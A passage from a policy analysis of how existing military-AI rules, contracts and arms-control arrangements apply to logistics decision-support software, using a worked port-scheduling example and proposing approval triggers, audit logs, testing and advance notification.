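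The convention works by consensus, however, so one state can block a text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the last night of the conference, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., after Russian objections, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus and left its legal status open.

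News reports of the result differ in tone. The headline of CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) emphasises the agreement to talk, but its summary calls the agreement watered down and attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) says most states favoured a binding agreement. Løvold, who criticises the outcome, stresses what the majority gave up. All three accounts are consistent with the same compromise. The wording makes little difference for logistics, because the talks are still about lethal autonomous weapons.

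### Broader texts with weaker duties

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. The declaration isn't legally binding. It covers military AI in general, and the State Department's explanation mentions decision-support systems and payroll. States that endorse it promise to train users, test systems, keep their methods auditable and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise that senior officials will oversee "high-consequence applications".

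A government could apply that last promise to port software, but only if it first recognised the choice of port as high-consequence. In the example, the transport officer sees only an extra 100 tons a day. Someone who already understood the political danger would probably have stopped the shipment without the declaration.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life, and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, with a focus on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. A second resolution, in 2025, arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. Both resolutions clearly cover logistics and planning, but neither specifies what militaries should do in those areas.

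Section 1533 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026, which is binding law, requires the Defense Department to set up a team to assess and oversee the AI models it uses, and to develop a standard framework for doing so by 2027. Because the section concerns models and is not limited to weapons, it could cover a language model that writes schedules. But a model can pass a general assessment and still give bad advice about ports when someone connects it to an incomplete map. The section may also miss older kinds of software, because an ordinary scheduling program can solve the inequality in the port example without machine learning and might not count as an AI model.

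| Rule or text | Force | Targeting support | Operational planning | Force positioning | Sustainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon | No | No | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No binding rule yet | Perhaps, if linked to a weapon that can choose targets | No | No | No |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary promise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with senior oversight only for high-consequence uses |
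| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Recommendations | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| Section 1533 | Binding US law | Yes, if it uses an AI model | Yes, if it uses an AI model | Yes, if it uses an AI model | Yes, if it uses an AI model |

Other laws govern troop movements regardless of the software used. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces equipped for combat into a foreign country, unless the deployment relates only to supply, replacement, repair or training. Congress would probably hear about the brigade, but only after it had begun to arrive. A separate shipment of fuel to the frontier port might need no report. The United States would also need the allied government's permission to use the port, and that government's officials might know better than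 an American transport officer how the neighbours would react.

### Anthropic's contract limits

Contracts between AI companies and governments can also restrict how a military uses software. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over two such restrictions. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of people in the United States or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

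In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He argued that a company should not dictate the military's operational decisions and that its restrictions could endanger troops. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain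 risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Both sides already accepted the uses most relevant here. In his statement, Amodei cited Claude's work for the national security agencies, including operational planning, intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, as evidence of the company's commitment. The two restrictions would not have prevented Claude from suggesting the frontier port, or even from booking it without asking, because a port-booking program does not select or engage targets.

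OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced at about the same time, was slightly broader. Under the wording the company published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that law or department policy requires a person to approve. The contract therefore requires a person to approve the choice of port only if law or department policy already does.

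Amodei's concern about reliability could apply to logistics too, but companies have good reasons not to write such limits into their contracts. A company rarely knows where a shipment would alarm a rival state. If a company withdrew its model over a dispute about one port, planners might also lose the tool that tracked ammunition for troops already fighting. Parnell's objection is stronger for logistics than for fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon said it did not want.

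### Whether the neglect is real

The criticism that policymakers have neglected decision-support systems was more accurate before the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. Research institutes have since published long studies of these systems, but much of this work is still about choosing targets.

The IAPS memo's worked example is a list of targets, and most of the failures it describes end in a bad strike. For example, an enemy feeds the software false data, causing it to misidentify a target. The memo also warns that software may recommend escalatory courses of action because it doesn't adequately account for political consequences. This could happen with a transport plan as easily as with a strike plan, but the memo doesn't apply the warning outside targeting.

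Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons and decision-support systems more fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They list supply logistics, maintenance, conflict forecasting and wargaming as uses of decision support besides targeting, but limit their study to targeting because experts see it as a high-risk use.

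That is a sensible way to keep a study manageable, but it doesn't establish how risky the other uses are. Suppose, with invented figures, that errors in targeting software kill 2,000 people over a long campaign, and that each badly chosen troop movement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100,000. Each such movement would then cause 10 deaths on average, so 200 of them would match the expected harm from the targeting errors. If the chance were 1 in a million, it would take 20,000 such movements. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, so ranking the two risks is a matter of judgement.

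One argument for the focus on weapons is that a lawyer can check targeting software against the law of war. Its rules for attacks require commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions. Moving a brigade through an ally's port with the ally's consent is normally lawful, even if unwise. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Blanchard and Bruun note that it is unclear how far this duty covers decision-support software. The ICRC has argued that it covers software that is built into weapon platforms or influences how forces use weapons. The port program could easily pass such a review, because the review would not cover escalation.

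Supply errors are also easier to correct than strikes, because deaths cannot be undone. If a program sends tyres to the wrong depot, a truck can bring them back. This is a good reason not to restrict most sustainment software, but it is a weaker one for movements that a rival can see. Ships sent by mistake can turn round, but by then the rival may have called up its reserves, and it need not stand them down.

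Another worry is that broadening the rules would make them less strict. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if the weapons talks included decision support, states would either cover only a few systems closely related to weapons or try to cover so much that the discussion became superficial. At the November conference, states could not agree to negotiate prohibitions even on weapons alone. This makes the worry more plausible, but it also shows that a narrow subject doesn't guarantee strict rules.

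These arguments are fairly convincing reasons to keep port schedules out of a weapons treaty, but much weaker reasons for a defence ministry to have no rule about software that suggests politically sensitive movements. A ministry could adopt such a rule without Russia's agreement and could exempt routine supplies such as tyres.

### Extending the rules for weapons

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement that uses software to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Operators would have to review every software-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. The military would keep readable records of the software's reasoning, and lawyers would review the systems as means or methods of warfare.

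As written, this would not have caught any problem at the frontier port before the cargo arrived, because there was no engagement and no target. Making a named person accountable for logistics decisions too would not have been enough, because the transport officer who approved the port had the authority but did not know how the rival government would see it. The records might have helped investigators afterwards, and keeping them would have taken almost no time.

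If a ministry required officers to review every logistics output, checking the 7,000 movement requirements in a medium-sized deployment database would take about 117 hours at one minute each. Ten officers could share the work, but most would stop paying attention before the end. A useful rule for logistics has to identify the movements that need closer review.

The memo's other recommendations are easier to adapt. They are to test whether software follows its operators' intent under time pressure and in situations prone to escalation, to set purchasing standards that require dependable records of a system's reasoning, and to train operators and commanders better. The tests could include a port near a frontier, but only if their designers thought to add one.

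Blanchard and Bruun compare three ways for states to handle decision support internationally: adding it to existing talks on autonomous weapons, setting up a separate process, or taking no specific approach. They conclude that any of these could be justified but recommend that states consider a separate process.

Adding decision support to the weapons talks would let diplomats use their expertise on human control, but it would be unlikely to help with the port. Diplomats would address the software closest to weapons first, and the result would face the same vetoes. Blanchard and Bruun also point out that diplomats have mostly avoided singling out AI in these talks, so they might miss problems specific to it. For logistics, that approach could be an advantage, since a conventional scheduling program can cause the same trouble as a language model.

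A separate process could cover planning and supply from the start. It might be an expert group under the same convention, or a new part of the broader discussions of military AI at the General Assembly or the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. But it would need time and money, and its rules might conflict with those for weapons. Diplomats would also have to decide whether to cover all decision support or only high-risk uses. If they covered only high-risk uses and ranked the risks in the usual way, they would probably start with targeting again, and the port software would still not be covered.

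Without a specific approach, the port would be covered only by general promises about testing and oversight. None of the three options would slow the ships in the short term. Negotiations would be slow, since talks on a better-known subject have already taken more than a decade.

### Approval for movements a rival can see

A defence ministry could also require human approval for certain movements because of how they might look to outside observers. Someone can see almost any ship, so the rule would need a short list of triggers rather than covering every visible movement. The list could include military cargo going to places near a rival's frontier, loading that starts before the political decision it is meant to support, and supplies that analysts treat as a sign of attack, such as fresh blood. Software could recommend these movements but not start them, and a lack of reply would not count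 as approval.

The approval would have to come from someone responsible for relations with the rival, or from a commander who had consulted such a person, because a second transport officer would add little knowledge of the rival. A rule based on distance from the frontier works even if nobody knows what the rival thinks of a particular port.

This rule would have caught both of the software's suggestions. Its cost can be worked out from the port example. Suppose the leaders decide on day 0, the original port starts unloading at once, and the second port has to wait *d* days for approval. By day 20 the two ports have unloaded

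500 × 20 + 100 × (20 − *d*) = 12,000 − 100*d* tons.

Each day of waiting therefore leaves 100 tons on the ships at the deadline. The two ports together handle 600 tons a day, so they need another four hours to clear those 100 tons. A two-day wait would delay the last cargo by eight hours. If the political adviser rejected the frontier port altogether, the move would take 24 days, but leaders would at least know they were choosing a four-day delay.

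Controlling early loading has a greater drawback. If the leaders don't allow loading to start before they decide, the brigade loses the four days it would have gained and arrives late unless it finds more port capacity. The rule would return the choice of whether to load early to the leaders, who may have good reasons to do so, for instance because arriving late would invite an attack.

If the triggers flag too many movements, an official might start approving requests without reading them, as people often do when software is usually right. In a medium-sized database, flagging 1 per cent of movements would give the official 70 to check, while flagging half would give 3,500. A rival who learned where the triggers were could also exploit the pauses they cause. Waiting for approval could leave a unit without ammunition once fighting has begun, so a sensible rule would loosen in wartime.

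### Logs and independent tests

A log for the port software would record what the planners asked for, which restrictions they set, which schedules the program rejected and who approved the one it chose. Blanchard and Bruun include audit trails among the measures from the weapons debate that also suit decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to keep the written reasoning that leads to a language model's answer. An ordinary scheduling program doesn't produce such reasoning, but an investigator could learn much the same thing from its restrictions and rejected schedules.

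The log would take seconds to write and would have shown whether someone had entered a wrong date or had meant to start early. It would not have stopped the first shipment to the frontier port, but it could have revealed a pattern if the software kept choosing such ports. In a crisis, a government could use the log to tell a rival within hours that the loading was a mistake. The rival might not believe this, especially without seeing the log, which few governments would share because it would contain details of their war plans.

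Independent testing could catch the problem before a crisis. Testers from outside the program office could put the software through the same port experiment as a language model, with a team playing the rival government. If the software chose the frontier port whenever doing so saved a few hours, its owners could add a restriction or a warning.

Such tests take up time before a program enters service rather than during a deployment, but programs now change during operations. A compulsory two-week test would have delayed every app that Transcom's staff built early in the Iran war. A more practical rule would require full tests for software that proposes or starts movements, and lighter checks for software that only summarises. Testers would also have to repeat the work after major updates, because a new model or port list could change the software's output.

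### Telling the other side

The measures so far work inside one government, but a government can also tell its rival about a military movement in advance. The best-known arrangement for this is the Vienna Document, which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it covers Europe and the former Soviet states of Central Asia.

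Participating states must normally give 42 days' notice of a military activity if it involves any of the following:

- 9,000 troops
- 250 battle tanks
- 500 armoured combat vehicles
- 250 large artillery pieces, mortars or rocket launchers

The threshold for giving notice of landings from the sea or by parachute is 3,000 troops. States must also invite observers to larger activities, generally those with at least 13,000 troops. If a commander orders an exercise without warning the troops, the state gives notice when the exercise begins.

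The brigade in the port example has several thousand soldiers and would probably fall below all these thresholds, so the Vienna Document would not have required notice wherever the cargo landed. Lowering the troop threshold to 3,000 would cover the brigade, but the usual notice period is more than twice as long as the brigade's 20-day schedule. A better rule for this case would require notice of the force's size and destination when loading began. This would not delay the shipment, but it would give up surprise and might help an enemy find the ships.

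Thresholds also encourage evasion. Before the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers, and several Western governments suspected that the real number was much higher. Planning software could make evasion easier without anyone intending it. If a planner enters 9,000 troops as a limit to avoid paperwork, a scheduling program can split a larger movement into two of 8,999. To prevent this, a rule would have to count related movements together, and states would argue about which ones were related.

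The Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity may be more useful for the port. A state worried about such activity can ask for an explanation, and the other state should reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not settle the matter, the worried state can ask for a meeting. The brigade's government could pause the frontier port for those 48 hours while it explained the shipment. If the original port kept working, the pause would leave 200 tons unfinished on day 20, about eight hours' work for the two ports. The rival could ask for this pause, which would give it some evidence that the government meant what it said.

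Advance notice of military activity only works if both sides take part honestly. Notice of an exercise can be a cover for an attack, and Russia had described its build-up near Ukraine as exercises. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the build-up. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours the document allows, and invaded less than two weeks later. In 2023 it stopped providing the yearly information on its forces that the document requires. The other members can still exchange information, but most of them are allies who have little reason to fear activity at each other's ports.
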